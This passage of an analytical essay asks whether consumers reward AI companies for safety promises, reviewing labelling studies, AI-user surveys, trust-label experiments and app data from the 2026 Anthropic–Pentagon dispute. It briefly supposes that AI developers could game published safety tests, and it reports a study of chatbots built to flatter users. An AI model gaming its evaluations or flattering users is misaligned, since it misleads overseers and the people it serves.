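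Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020) found a similar result on a larger scale in *The Impact of IoT Security Labelling on Consumer Product Choice and Willingness to Pay*. About 3,000 people in the UK took part in a choice experiment, a survey in which people pick between invented products whose features and prices vary at random. Participants were more likely to choose devices with a security label, and would pay more for them. But they spent no money, and a survey that lists "security label" beside the price draws more attention to the label than a small sticker on a box would.

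Sales under a real national scheme would be better evidence, but the United States has no such sales yet. The Biden administration announced a voluntary label, the US Cyber Trust Mark, in July 2023. *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rule that set up the programme, adds a code that shoppers can scan to see a product's entry in a public registry. The FCC, which runs the programme, lost its first lead administrator in December 2025 and named a replacement, the ioXt Alliance, in April 2026.

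The law firm Wiley reported in *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026) that the commissioner in charge hopes to see labels on products in 2027. The security requirements and the tests for them were still unsettled. Geller (2026) reported in *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program* that in late November the FCC was still seeking comment on the label's design and on how to deal with products that break the rules.

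Manufacturers may also hesitate to join because the FCC declined to protect participants from lawsuits. A company that displays the mark may have to defend doing so in court after a security failure. But this risk also makes false claims more expensive, which helps make the mark credible.

Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme, which began in 2020, has four levels. Manufacturers declare that their devices meet the first two, and independent laboratories test devices for the third and fourth. Emami-Naeini and colleagues list the scheme as voluntary, which it is for most devices, but in 2021 Singapore began requiring Wi-Fi routers to meet at least the lowest level. Shops there aren't allowed to sell new router models without a label, so router sales can't show whether buyers prefer a label to none.

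### What people say and what they buy

Economists distinguish stated preference, what people say they would choose, from revealed preference, what they choose when they spend their own money. Stated preferences for ethical products are strong. Tully and Winer (2014), in *The Role of the Beneficiary in Willingness to Pay for Socially Responsible Products*, combined the results of more than 80 papers. On average, 60% of respondents would pay extra for a socially responsible product, and the average premium was 16.8%. People would pay more for products that helped other people, for example through better working conditions, than for those that helped the environment. If that carries over to AI, promises to prevent deaths should appeal to customers more than promises to save energy.

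Fewer people pay more for ethically made goods than say they would. In a 1999 survey, 76% of Americans said they would pay 25 dollars for a 20-dollar garment if they knew it didn't come from a sweatshop. Hiscox and Smyth compare this with an experiment by Kimeldorf and colleagues, who sold two identical groups of athletic socks in a Michigan department store and labelled one group "Good Working Conditions". When the labelled socks cost more, about 25% of customers bought them.

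The difference between 76% and 25% does not measure exactly how much people exaggerate, since the two groups were considering different products at different prices. Sales from the period when both kinds of socks cost the same are better evidence. Anyone who cared even slightly about working conditions, and who noticed and believed the label, should have chosen the labelled pair. Only 43% did. Many of the others may not have seen or trusted the label, so the gap between surveys and sales can arise because the first two premises of the consumer argument fail, as well as the third.

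People also spend nothing when they answer a survey, and they may not want to tell an interviewer that they don't care about sweatshops. But surveys aren't always far off. In a 2006 survey, more than half of US coffee buyers said they would pay at least a dollar a pound extra for Fair Trade. When the New England stores charged an extra dollar, French Roast buyers mostly kept buying, but many buyers of the cheaper blend did not. A survey average could be badly wrong about buyers of the cheaper blend even if it was roughly right about French Roast buyers.

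Fair Trade coffee had a little over 3% of the US retail coffee market at the time of the experiments, but that share may understate demand because shoppers can only buy what stores stock.

Large sets of sales records avoid the artificial setting of a survey. *Do Consumers Care About ESG?* (Meier, Servaes and colleagues, 2023) matched barcode-level sales in US shops to ratings of the manufacturers' environmental and social conduct. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance.) Products from companies with higher ratings sold better, especially in richer counties and Democratic-leaning ones. *Consumers Care About Sustainability—and Back It Up with Their Wallets* (McKinsey and NielsenIQ, 2023) compared products with and without ESG-related claims on their packaging. Over five years, sales of products with these claims grew by 28% in total, against 20% for those without.

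Neither comparison is as convincing as the coffee experiment, because sales depend on what sellers do as well as what buyers want. Companies choose which products to put claims on, and they may choose the ones they already plan to advertise heavily or sell to richer customers. A well-managed company may also earn high ratings and make better products, which would raise its sales even if no shopper cared about its conduct. Hainmueller and colleagues raised the same problem with earlier research on "dolphin-safe" tuna, whose market share rose substantially after the label appeared in 1990.

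### Changing the recipe

A label can improve a product even if most buyers ignore it, because the manufacturer may change the product before it has to display an unflattering figure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sells ten million boxes of biscuits a year at a profit of one dollar each. A new label will reveal an unhealthy fat, and 5% of customers will read it and stop buying, which would cost the company 500,000 dollars a year. If a healthier recipe costs 300,000 dollars a year, the company will switch to it, and customers who ignore the label will get healthier biscuits too.

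In that case, the threat of losing customers changed the product, but a researcher who looked only at sales would see no effect because nobody left. This matters for the consumer argument because a company could improve its conduct for fear of losing customers even if their purchases never visibly changed.

Food labels provide some evidence that labeling changes both what consumers eat and what manufacturers put in their products. Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues (2019) combined 60 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices*. Labels reduced consumers' intake of calories by 6.6% and total fat by 10.6%, and increased their vegetable intake by 13.5%. Labels also led manufacturers to cut the sodium in their products by 8.9% and artificial trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease, by 64.3%.

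The trans fat result is far larger than any of the changes in what people ate, but it is based on only three studies, and the sodium result on four. Manufacturers made no significant change to calories, saturated fat or fibre. Trans fat was also unusually easy to reduce. Its dangers were well known by the time the United States made manufacturers list it on packages in 2006, other fats could replace it, and some cities were starting to ban it from restaurants. The label contributed to the reduction, but it is hard to say how much.

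Restaurant hygiene is closer to AI safety in that diners can't see into the kitchen. In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a card to display to customers, showing the letter grade from their latest inspection. Jin and Leslie (2003) found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that inspection scores rose and restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to their hygiene. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness appeared to fall by about 20% compared with the rest of California.

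The last finding became a popular example of what disclosure can do, but it did not hold up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, pointed out that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before grading began. Admissions there were unusually high as a result and would have fallen anyway. Other Southern California counties saw the same fall without changing how they graded restaurants. The outbreak therefore violated the original comparison's assumption of parallel trends.

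The evidence on scores and revenue still suggests that customers paid attention and restaurants responded. But higher scores may exaggerate how much cleaner the kitchens became. An inspector who knows that one more point will turn a B into an A may be tempted to award it. A restaurant can also learn to do well on the inspector's checklist without becoming safer in ways the checklist leaves out. AI developers could do the same with published safety tests, so a rising score would need checking against actual harm.

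### What a compulsory label can show about a voluntary promise

The most striking changes to products followed labels that companies had little or no freedom to refuse. The table compares some of the labels with the AI commitments.

| Label or promise | Did the law require it? | Who checks it? | Who mainly benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Trade coffee | No | Outside certifier | Farmers |
| Fair-labour signs in New York and the outlets | No | Seller or manufacturer | Factory workers |
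| US Cyber Trust Mark | No | Outside administrators and laboratories | Buyers |
| US trans fat label | Yes | Manufacturer, under government rules | Buyers |
| Los Angeles hygiene grades | Yes, in most of the county | Government inspectors | Buyers |
| White House and Seoul AI commitments | No | Mostly the company itself | The public at large |

Mandatory labels stop companies from leaving out bad results and letting shoppers assume that their products are average, a tactic that worked well for makers of insecure speakers in the smart-speaker study. A biscuit maker had to change its recipe or show the trans fat figure on the package. Under a voluntary scheme, an AI developer that dislikes its results can describe them vaguely or choose not to take part.

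The compulsory labels also included a measurement, such as grams of fat or an inspection score, that customers could use to compare products. Most AI commitments describe what a company intends to do, so even a law requiring every developer to publish its commitments would not give customers a number to compare.

However, Shangguan and colleagues found no significant difference between voluntary and legally required labels. Their analysis included only three or four studies of each main product change, so it could easily have missed a large difference. Even a voluntary food label also tells people about something they will eat. Trans fat and dirty kitchens harm the customer directly, so companies had reason to fear losing customers. The experiments with labels that help strangers are a closer match for catastrophic AI risk. They measured what shoppers bought over a few weeks or months, but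 did not test whether any farm or factory treated its workers better as a result.

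## What AI users know, believe and would pay for

AI companies mostly publish their safety promises in long documents that customers have to look for, whereas a shopper could read the Fair Trade label on a coffee bin in a second. Surveys and experiments on AI products can test whether buyers learn of a promise, believe it and value it enough to choose differently, which are the first three premises of the consumer argument.

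The most detailed survey is Zou's *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026). In June 2026, Zou surveyed 1,999 US adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month, and weighted the sample to resemble American AI users in age and education. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them, Google's Gemini for 25% and Anthropic's Claude for 7%. The participants came from Prolific, an online panel whose members are paid to take surveys, so they may be more comfortable with technology than other users. Zou works for Profound, a marketing-analytics firm with a commercial interest in how consumers see these brands.

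### What users know

More than 80% of the users said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations. Yet about 60% did not know whether their own assistant trains on those conversations, and only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection.

Zou did not ask about safety frameworks or tests for dangerous abilities. A company's training policy affects users directly, and many assistants let them change it in the settings. If most users still don't know that policy, even fewer probably know what the company has promised about biological weapons or stolen model weights.

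Zou also counted how many of five protective measures each person had taken, such as deleting their history or paying for a more private plan. People who knew their assistant's training policy had taken an average of 0.34 more measures than people who did not, after adjusting for age, education, concern and other factors. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more. Zou concludes that people fail to protect their privacy because they lack information, not because they don't care.

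The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. A two-point difference in concern predicts as much action as knowing the policy does, so whether knowledge or concern matters more depends partly on the scale used to measure concern. People may also learn the policy because they opened the settings to protect themselves, in which case the action led to the knowledge. All the factors together explain only 18% of the variation in what people did. If Zou is right, though, AI companies that want credit for their promises would gain more by publicising them than by persuading customers to worry.

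### Whom users trust

When people ranked the platforms by trust, Claude did best. Of the 592 people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% put Claude higher. Of the 535 who ranked both Claude and Gemini, 66% did. ChatGPT beat Gemini by 60% to 40%.

Claude's users were far more likely to trust it than people who had heard of it but did not use it. Among users, 76% ranked it among their three most trusted platforms, compared with 41% of non-users. For ChatGPT, the figures were about 78% of users and 54% of non-users. Users trusted the two platforms at similar rates, so the gap is larger for Claude because fewer non-users trusted it.

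Zou's explanation is that "trust is earned through use", but Zou acknowledges that the survey cannot establish this. People who already trust a company are more likely to try its product. Suppose 1,000 people have heard of Claude, 560 of them rank it in their top three, and using it changes nobody's opinion. If 330 of those 560 people use Claude, and 104 of the other 440 do, then 76% of users and 41% of non-users will rank it in their top three, which are the percentages Zou reports.

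The consumer argument is stronger if trust leads people to use AI, because a reputation for safety could then attract customers. If people come to trust AI by using it, they are presumably responding to what they experience, such as helpful answers, and not to how well a company guards its model weights.

The rankings also don't show what people trusted a company to do. Someone who ranked Claude first might have been thinking of its accuracy, its handling of private data or Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Whatever people trusted Claude for, no more than 7% of users had it as their main assistant.

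Trust in AI may have more effect on whether people pay for it than on how much they pay. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a survey about AI agents, which carry out tasks for people. Each extra unit of trust in AI multiplied the odds that someone would pay a monthly fee by 1.52, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 60%. Among people who would pay something, trust had no detectable relationship with the amount. The survey measured trust in AI generally, but if the pattern also holds for individual companies, a trusted company should expect more customers rather than higher prices.

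### Turning choices into dollars

Zou ran a choice experiment to put a price on privacy. Each participant chose six times between two invented subscription plans, and could refuse both. The plans varied at random in monthly price, whether human reviewers read conversations, whether the company trains its models on them, and whether answers contain sponsored content.

Zou analysed the choices with a conditional logit, a standard model of how people choose between options. It assigns each plan a utility, a number for how attractive the plan is:

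*U = a × Review + b × Training + c × Sponsored + p × Price + e*

Review, Training and Sponsored equal 1 if the plan has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. The model estimates the weights *a*, *b*, *c* and *p* from people's choices, and a weight is negative if the feature puts people off. The last term, *e*, is random and covers everything else that affects the choice. If *V* is the utility without the random term, the probability of choosing plan 1 over plan 2 is:

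*exp(V₁) / (exp(V₁) + exp(V₂))*

Dividing a feature's weight by the weight on price gives the monthly amount that would make up for the feature. With invented weights of −0.448 for *a* and −0.04 for *p*, avoiding human review is worth 0.448/0.04 = 11.20 dollars a month. If two plans cost the same and only one involves human review, about 61% of people would choose the one without it. If the plan without human review cost 11.20 dollars a month more, people would split evenly.

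Zou's actual estimates were:

| Feature to avoid | Value per month | Share of choices in which it was the main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human review of conversations | $11.20 | 29% |
| Sponsored answers | $6.46 | 16% |
| Training on conversations | $2.97 | 16% |

Price was the main reason for the remaining 38% of choices. People would pay more for privacy when the task was more sensitive. The value of avoiding human review rose from $9.45 a month for non-sensitive tasks to $15.24 for highly sensitive ones.

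These are stated preferences, and nobody paid anything. Only 25% of ChatGPT's users pay for a personal plan, so it is hard to believe that the typical user would pay another 11 dollars a month for one privacy guarantee. Zou also left out the choices in which people refused both plans, so the estimates describe only people willing to take one of them. The order of the three features is more believable than the amounts, and Zou likewise treats the figures as relative values rather than market prices.

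People may pay realistic sums for privacy when the guarantee is strong enough. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. The average bid was close to the theoretical optimum, though people who used personalised AI tended to bid too much. But the label removed all uncertainty, which the researchers suggest many real labels could not do. No AI developer can honestly guarantee that nobody will steal or misuse its model.

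### The missing price of safety

Zou's figures are weak evidence of what people would pay for protection against an AI-assisted epidemic, because every feature in the experiment benefits the person who pays for it, while that protection would mostly benefit strangers.

No published study seems to estimate what consumers would pay for a developer to manage catastrophic risks, or for a better safety record. One of the closest is *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), an experiment in which 829 people in the United States, Australia, China and Germany chose between AI systems with different ethical traits for medical, financial or educational use. The experiment shows which kind of system people would rather use, but a system can treat its users well even if its developer protects the model weights poorly.

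Researchers who study why people choose an AI assistant may not ask about safety. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) had users rate the importance of nine possible reasons, including answer quality, speed, price and recommendations from friends. The developer's safety record was not among them. The closest item, "censorship/content policy alignment", concerns what the assistant will and won't discuss.

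Awan and colleagues found that 82% of 170 active users used at least two assistants. This supports the consumer argument, because many customers could leave a company that broke a promise without having to learn a new product. But they could just as easily leave a company for being too cautious. Content filtering and false answers were the two most common complaints, and users tended to choose xAI's Grok for its content policy. Awan and colleagues recruited mainly through Reddit and professional networks, so enthusiasts are heavily overrepresented in their sample.

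A safety promise might cover its cost even if each user would pay only a little more for it. In the earlier example of a company with ten million subscribers, a promise that costs 30 million dollars a year costs 25 cents per subscriber per month. That is about 2% of what Zou's participants said they would pay to avoid human review. A safety measure that costs 300 million dollars a year would need 2.50 dollars a month from each subscriber, and people are much less likely to pay that for a benefit that goes mostly to others. Researchers could test both amounts by adding a feature to Zou's hypothetical plans, such as an outside audit of the developer's protection against weapons misuse.

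### Do labels make people trust AI?

A label could help make the first two premises true by informing customers about a company's conduct and giving them a reason to believe the information. Experiments with labels on AI products have produced conflicting results.

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) tested how a real Swiss label affects trust in AI. Companies can earn the label by passing an independent audit against 35 criteria, mostly about security, data protection and reliability. In the study, 302 Swiss participants imagined AI in one high-stakes setting, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes setting, such as recommending music. They rated their trust from 0 to 100, learned about the label, and then rated the same AI again with the label attached.

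With the label, trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 in the high-stakes settings and from 66.7 to 73.3 in the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the AI rose by 8.4 points in the high-stakes settings and 4.6 points in the low-stakes ones. People still trusted labeled AI in high-stakes settings less than unlabeled AI in low-stakes ones.

The design probably exaggerates these effects. The same people gave both ratings within a 15-minute survey. Between the ratings, the researchers asked them whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision, so they could easily guess what the study was about. No control group gave two ratings without seeing the label, so it is unclear how much the scores would have risen anyway.

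In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026), 100 participants saw invented smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label rating their trustworthiness as low, medium or high. Better ratings raised trust, the intention to use the product and the extra amount people said they would pay. *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025) reported similar results for trust and price in an earlier experiment, which tested labels about data security and privacy with 102 people.

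But the traffic-light labels did not change what participants thought of the brands. A safety label on one product may therefore not improve a company's general reputation, although participants saw each brand with its label only once before judging it.

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals on AI systems generally had no effect on trust, except that participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal also trusted the AI more. Participants most wanted seals showing that somebody had verified the system, but they also found those seals the hardest to understand.

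*Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a label could change what people do even if it doesn't change how they feel. The study asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited 100,000 euros and could let an adviser invest some of it. Each participant had one of four advisers: an AI with no quality assurance, an AI certified by TÜV (a German inspection body best known for checking cars), an AI that had passed formal verification (a mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified), or a certified human adviser.

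| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither trust nor the sums invested differed significantly between the three AI advisers, even though the median of 65,000 euros seems to support the idea, raised in the paper's title, that verification is "decisive for investment behavior". If the labels had no effect, differences in investment at least as large as those observed would arise by chance more than 40% of the time.

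The experiment doesn't rule out a useful effect either. Given how widely the answers varied, verification could have done anything from lowering the average investment by about 3,000 euros to raising it by about 12,000. Investing is closer to behaviour than a trust rating is, but the inheritance was imaginary and participants could not lose money.

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, studied a weaker kind of label, a description with no audit behind it. They gave 478 people a definition of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI" and then described AI that helps with driving. The word made no detectable difference to how much people blamed the AI for a bad outcome or how confident they would feel using it. On a longer questionnaire, the "trustworthy" group rated the AI as easier to use and more benevolent, but the other ratings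 did not differ. With 13 comparisons in all, one or both of those differences could be due to chance. The experiment had no group without a label, so it cannot show whether either word is better than none.

### When the label is a warning

A warning should be easier to believe than praise, because companies rarely criticise their own products. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw no label. Others saw a banner throughout the conversation saying that the chatbot was an AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that it might do so and that this harms relationships and well-being.

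The plain statement that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. The two warnings about flattery slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot, how objective it seemed and how likely they were to use it again. The largest effect was 0.18 standard deviations, so about 57% of people who saw no label trusted the chatbot more than the average person who saw the warning did.

The warnings did not reliably change how sure people were that they were in the right, or whether they intended to repair the relationship. The stronger warning reduced trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations, which was statistically significant, and people's belief that they were right by 0.09, which was not. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change what people think of an AI without reducing its influence on them, but these two effects are almost the same size. A safer conclusion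 is that the warnings had small effects on opinions of the chatbot and small or no effects on its influence.

The small fall in willingness to return is the most relevant result for the consumer argument. The banner stayed on the screen throughout and described a risk to the user. A safety framework on a company's website is much easier to miss and mostly concerns risks to other people, so it would probably affect customers' choices even less.

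### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so nobody can attribute their conflicting results to a single cause.

| Experiment | Who vouched for the AI | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues | Independent auditors | Same people, before and after | Trust and willingness to use rose |
| Pfeuffer, traffic lights | Nobody specified | Same people, different labels | Trust and stated price rose |
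| Tausch and colleagues | TÜV, or a mathematical proof | Different people | No significant change in trust or investment |
| Dorsch and Deroy | Unnamed AI experts, who defined the term | Different people | Two ratings rose, most did not |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Nobody; the label was a warning | Different people | Small falls in trust, little change in influence |

Who issues the label seems to matter. Wischnewski and colleagues found an effect only among people who trusted the issuer, and Scharowski and colleagues' interviewees wanted auditors with no financial ties to the company. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, for *Bridging the Communication Gap*. They found that the credibility of the labelling authority strongly influenced interviewees' trust, though some preferred companies to certify themselves. But a well-known issuer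 isn't enough, since TÜV's name did not help the robo-adviser.

People also have to understand what the label covers. When Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people, 11 thought the "security" criteria matched what they had in mind, but only two thought so about "fair user interaction". Tausch and colleagues told participants plainly that certification did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly, which may have cancelled the label's reassurance. AI companies face the same difficulty with promises about "severe" risks and "intolerable" thresholds, terms that few customers could explain.

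Whether participants can compare labels may matter even more. The clearest positive results come from experiments in which each person saw the AI both with and without a label, or with labels of different levels. Seeing more than one version draws attention to the label, as it does when a shop puts certified and uncertified products side by side, but someone who opens the same AI app every day makes no such comparison.

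A label may also have less effect on a product that people already trust. Fischer and colleagues discuss this idea, called the trust tipping point, as a possible explanation for why some studies find no effect. The Swiss results are consistent with it, since the label raised trust more in the high-stakes settings, where trust began lower. If the idea is right, the AI companies with the best reputations would gain the least from certification.

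None of these label experiments recorded a purchase, but the market experiment by Erlei and colleagues came closer by paying participants for good choices. Without accuracy scores, participants used AI too little when most systems were good and too much when most were bad, and they improved only slightly over ten rounds. If customers learn this slowly when they see the result of every decision, they have little chance of finding out on their own which developer is careful about rare disasters.

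In both of Pfeuffer's experiments, participants trusted unlabelled products about as much as products with a medium label. A company that expected a red light would therefore do better to show no label, like the makers of insecure devices in the smart-speaker study. Labels could still matter if customers, unlike these participants, became suspicious of products without them.

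## The 2026 Pentagon dispute as a test of consumer response

In late February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use of its Claude models. The US government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude, and OpenAI signed its own agreement with the military. Within days, many Americans had deleted ChatGPT or downloaded Claude. The episode is the closest thing yet to a market test of the consumer argument. Unlike the label experiments, it offers evidence of how customers respond when a real AI company keeps a promise despite serious consequences. But several other things were affecting both companies' sales, which makes the evidence hard to interpret.

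### Three days in February

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to 200 million dollars. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, the Pentagon was pressing four leading developers to let the military use their AI for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic would not lift its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human involved. A senior official told Axios that both categories had large grey areas and that the military could not negotiate every use with a supplier.

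The Pentagon also feared that Claude might stop working in the middle of an operation. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, Anthropic asked the contractor Palantir whether the forces had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, took it as a threat and said it made the department's leaders realise how much they depended on one company (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*).

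On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on the 26th. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) pointed out that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and argued that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He wrote that current models were "simply not reliable enough" to power autonomous weapons, but did not rule out such weapons permanently.

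President Trump then called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company" and told every federal agency to phase out the company's technology within six months. Hegseth said he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement to put OpenAI's models on the Pentagon's classified network, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*.

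OpenAI said it had kept the limits Anthropic was defending. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two "red lines" and adds a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The company argued that its contract protected these limits better than Anthropic's had, because its models would run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's own safeguards in place and its staff overseeing them. It also opposed Anthropic's designation and asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms.

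### What OpenAI changed

Many users were not persuaded. They spread "Cancel ChatGPT" on social media and posted guides to switching to Claude, and a boycott campaign called QuitGPT grew. Any participant totals from QuitGPT are the campaign's own claims, and people who join a boycott online may not have cancelled anything.

On 2 March, three days after announcing the deal, Altman conceded that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. OpenAI published new contract language the same day. The original text had barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which seemed to permit constrained monitoring. The new text bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with commercially bought personal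 data, the loophole Amodei had described. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that the two sides had not yet formally signed the changes.

OpenAI announced no change to the contract's language on weapons. That language bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so it adds little if they don't require human control. OpenAI relies instead on the cloud-only arrangement, arguing that such weapons would need a model running on the device.

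The amendment is the best evidence from the dispute that a public reaction can change a company's terms. But The Decoder reports that OpenAI employees publicly questioned the deal too, and nobody can separate their influence from that of users. OpenAI also kept the contract. Whether the new wording changed anything the military does is an extreme example of a credence attribute, since the work is classified and customers can't check.

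### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged both designations. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for protected speech (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*). Lin struck down one designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors do no business with the company.

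On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic meant well, but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and could therefore stop it from doing things the military needs. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

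Judge Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deliberate subversion, not at a supplier that openly enforces its own restrictions. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, reports that Anthropic petitioned on 13 October, and thinks the full court will probably rehear the case. The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse was writing.

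The ruling matters for the consumer argument because it increases what a company could lose by keeping a use restriction. Henderson warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to agree to the government's demands or risk the same label. If the decision stands, customers would have to make up for more than one lost contract.

### Reading the app figures

The most widely quoted number from the dispute is a 295% rise in US uninstalls of ChatGPT from Friday 27 February to Saturday 28 February. It comes from Sensor Tower, a market-research firm that estimates app use, and *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives the daily figures. The rise means that 3.95 times as many people deleted the app on Saturday as on Friday, but it doesn't measure the share of users who left.

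If 0.1% of ChatGPT's users deleted the app on a normal day (an invented figure), a 295% rise would take that to about 0.4%, and 99.6% of users would still have the app on Saturday night. Lee also reports that uninstalls over the first four days averaged 200% above the previous month's level, or triple. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026) puts the peak later, in the week of 9–15 March, at a similar level. If uninstalls ran at triple the normal rate for all 16 days to 15 March, the extra loss in this example would be 3.2% of users. That would be a serious loss for a fortnight, but much smaller than "295%" suggests.

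Successive daily changes also have to be multiplied, not added. ChatGPT's downloads rose 14% on Friday and fell 13% on Saturday, which left them about 1% below Thursday's level (1.14 × 0.87 = 0.99). The table applies the same calculation to Lee's other US figures.

| Measure | Friday | Saturday | Sunday | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% | 6% below Thursday |
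| ChatGPT daily users | | −13% | −5% | 17% below Friday |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | | About double Thursday |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% | 27% above Thursday |
| Claude in-app revenue | +28% | +25% | | 60% above Thursday |

The 17% fall in ChatGPT's daily users includes the usual weekend dip in chatbot use. Compared with the previous week, daily users fell by only 2%. Visits to ChatGPT's website fell by 17% from the previous week, so the drop may have been larger among people who use it in a browser.

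Reviews are the weakest evidence, because writing one is free. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose by 775% on Saturday, another 100% on Sunday and another 480% on Monday, when there were over 5,000. These figures imply there were only about 50 on Friday.

Claude's gains are more impressive, and the revenue figure deserves the most weight because it measures spending. But Claude started small; Lee puts ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's. If 1% of ChatGPT's users had installed Claude and kept both apps, Claude's audience would have grown by 60% while ChatGPT's stayed the same.

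Daniel McCarthy, a marketing professor who studies the AI market, said that OpenAI's active users were "basically flat in the immediate aftermath" of the dispute, while Anthropic's "went way up" (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026, *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum*). He attributes this to the controversy drawing new attention to AI assistants generally. A small company can therefore gain a lot from a promise that appeals to very few of its rival's customers, while the rival's user count barely changes. The reward for keeping a promise and the penalty for seeming to abandon one can differ greatly in size.

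### Did the customers stay?

Boycotts often fade quickly. In *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*, Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu (2023) studied sales at the food company Goya after its chief executive praised Trump in July 2020. Critics called for a boycott, and supporters called for a "buycott", or deliberately buying the company's products. The boycott dominated social media, but Goya's sales rose by 22% before the increase disappeared within three weeks.

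Claude's growth lasted longer. Indagari, which analyses card payments by about 28 million US consumers, found that by mid-May, 11 weeks after Anthropic's refusal, Claude's paying customers and revenue had both grown by roughly 75% since January. Both had kept growing after a spike in sign-ups in March (The Next Web, 2026, *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned*).

Subscribers may be easier to keep than grocery shoppers. A shopper decides whether to buy Goya again on every trip to the supermarket, whereas a subscription renews until somebody cancels it. A person who downloads Claude in protest may also discover that they like it. They would then stay because of the product rather than the refusal that attracted them, and Anthropic could break its promise later without necessarily losing them.

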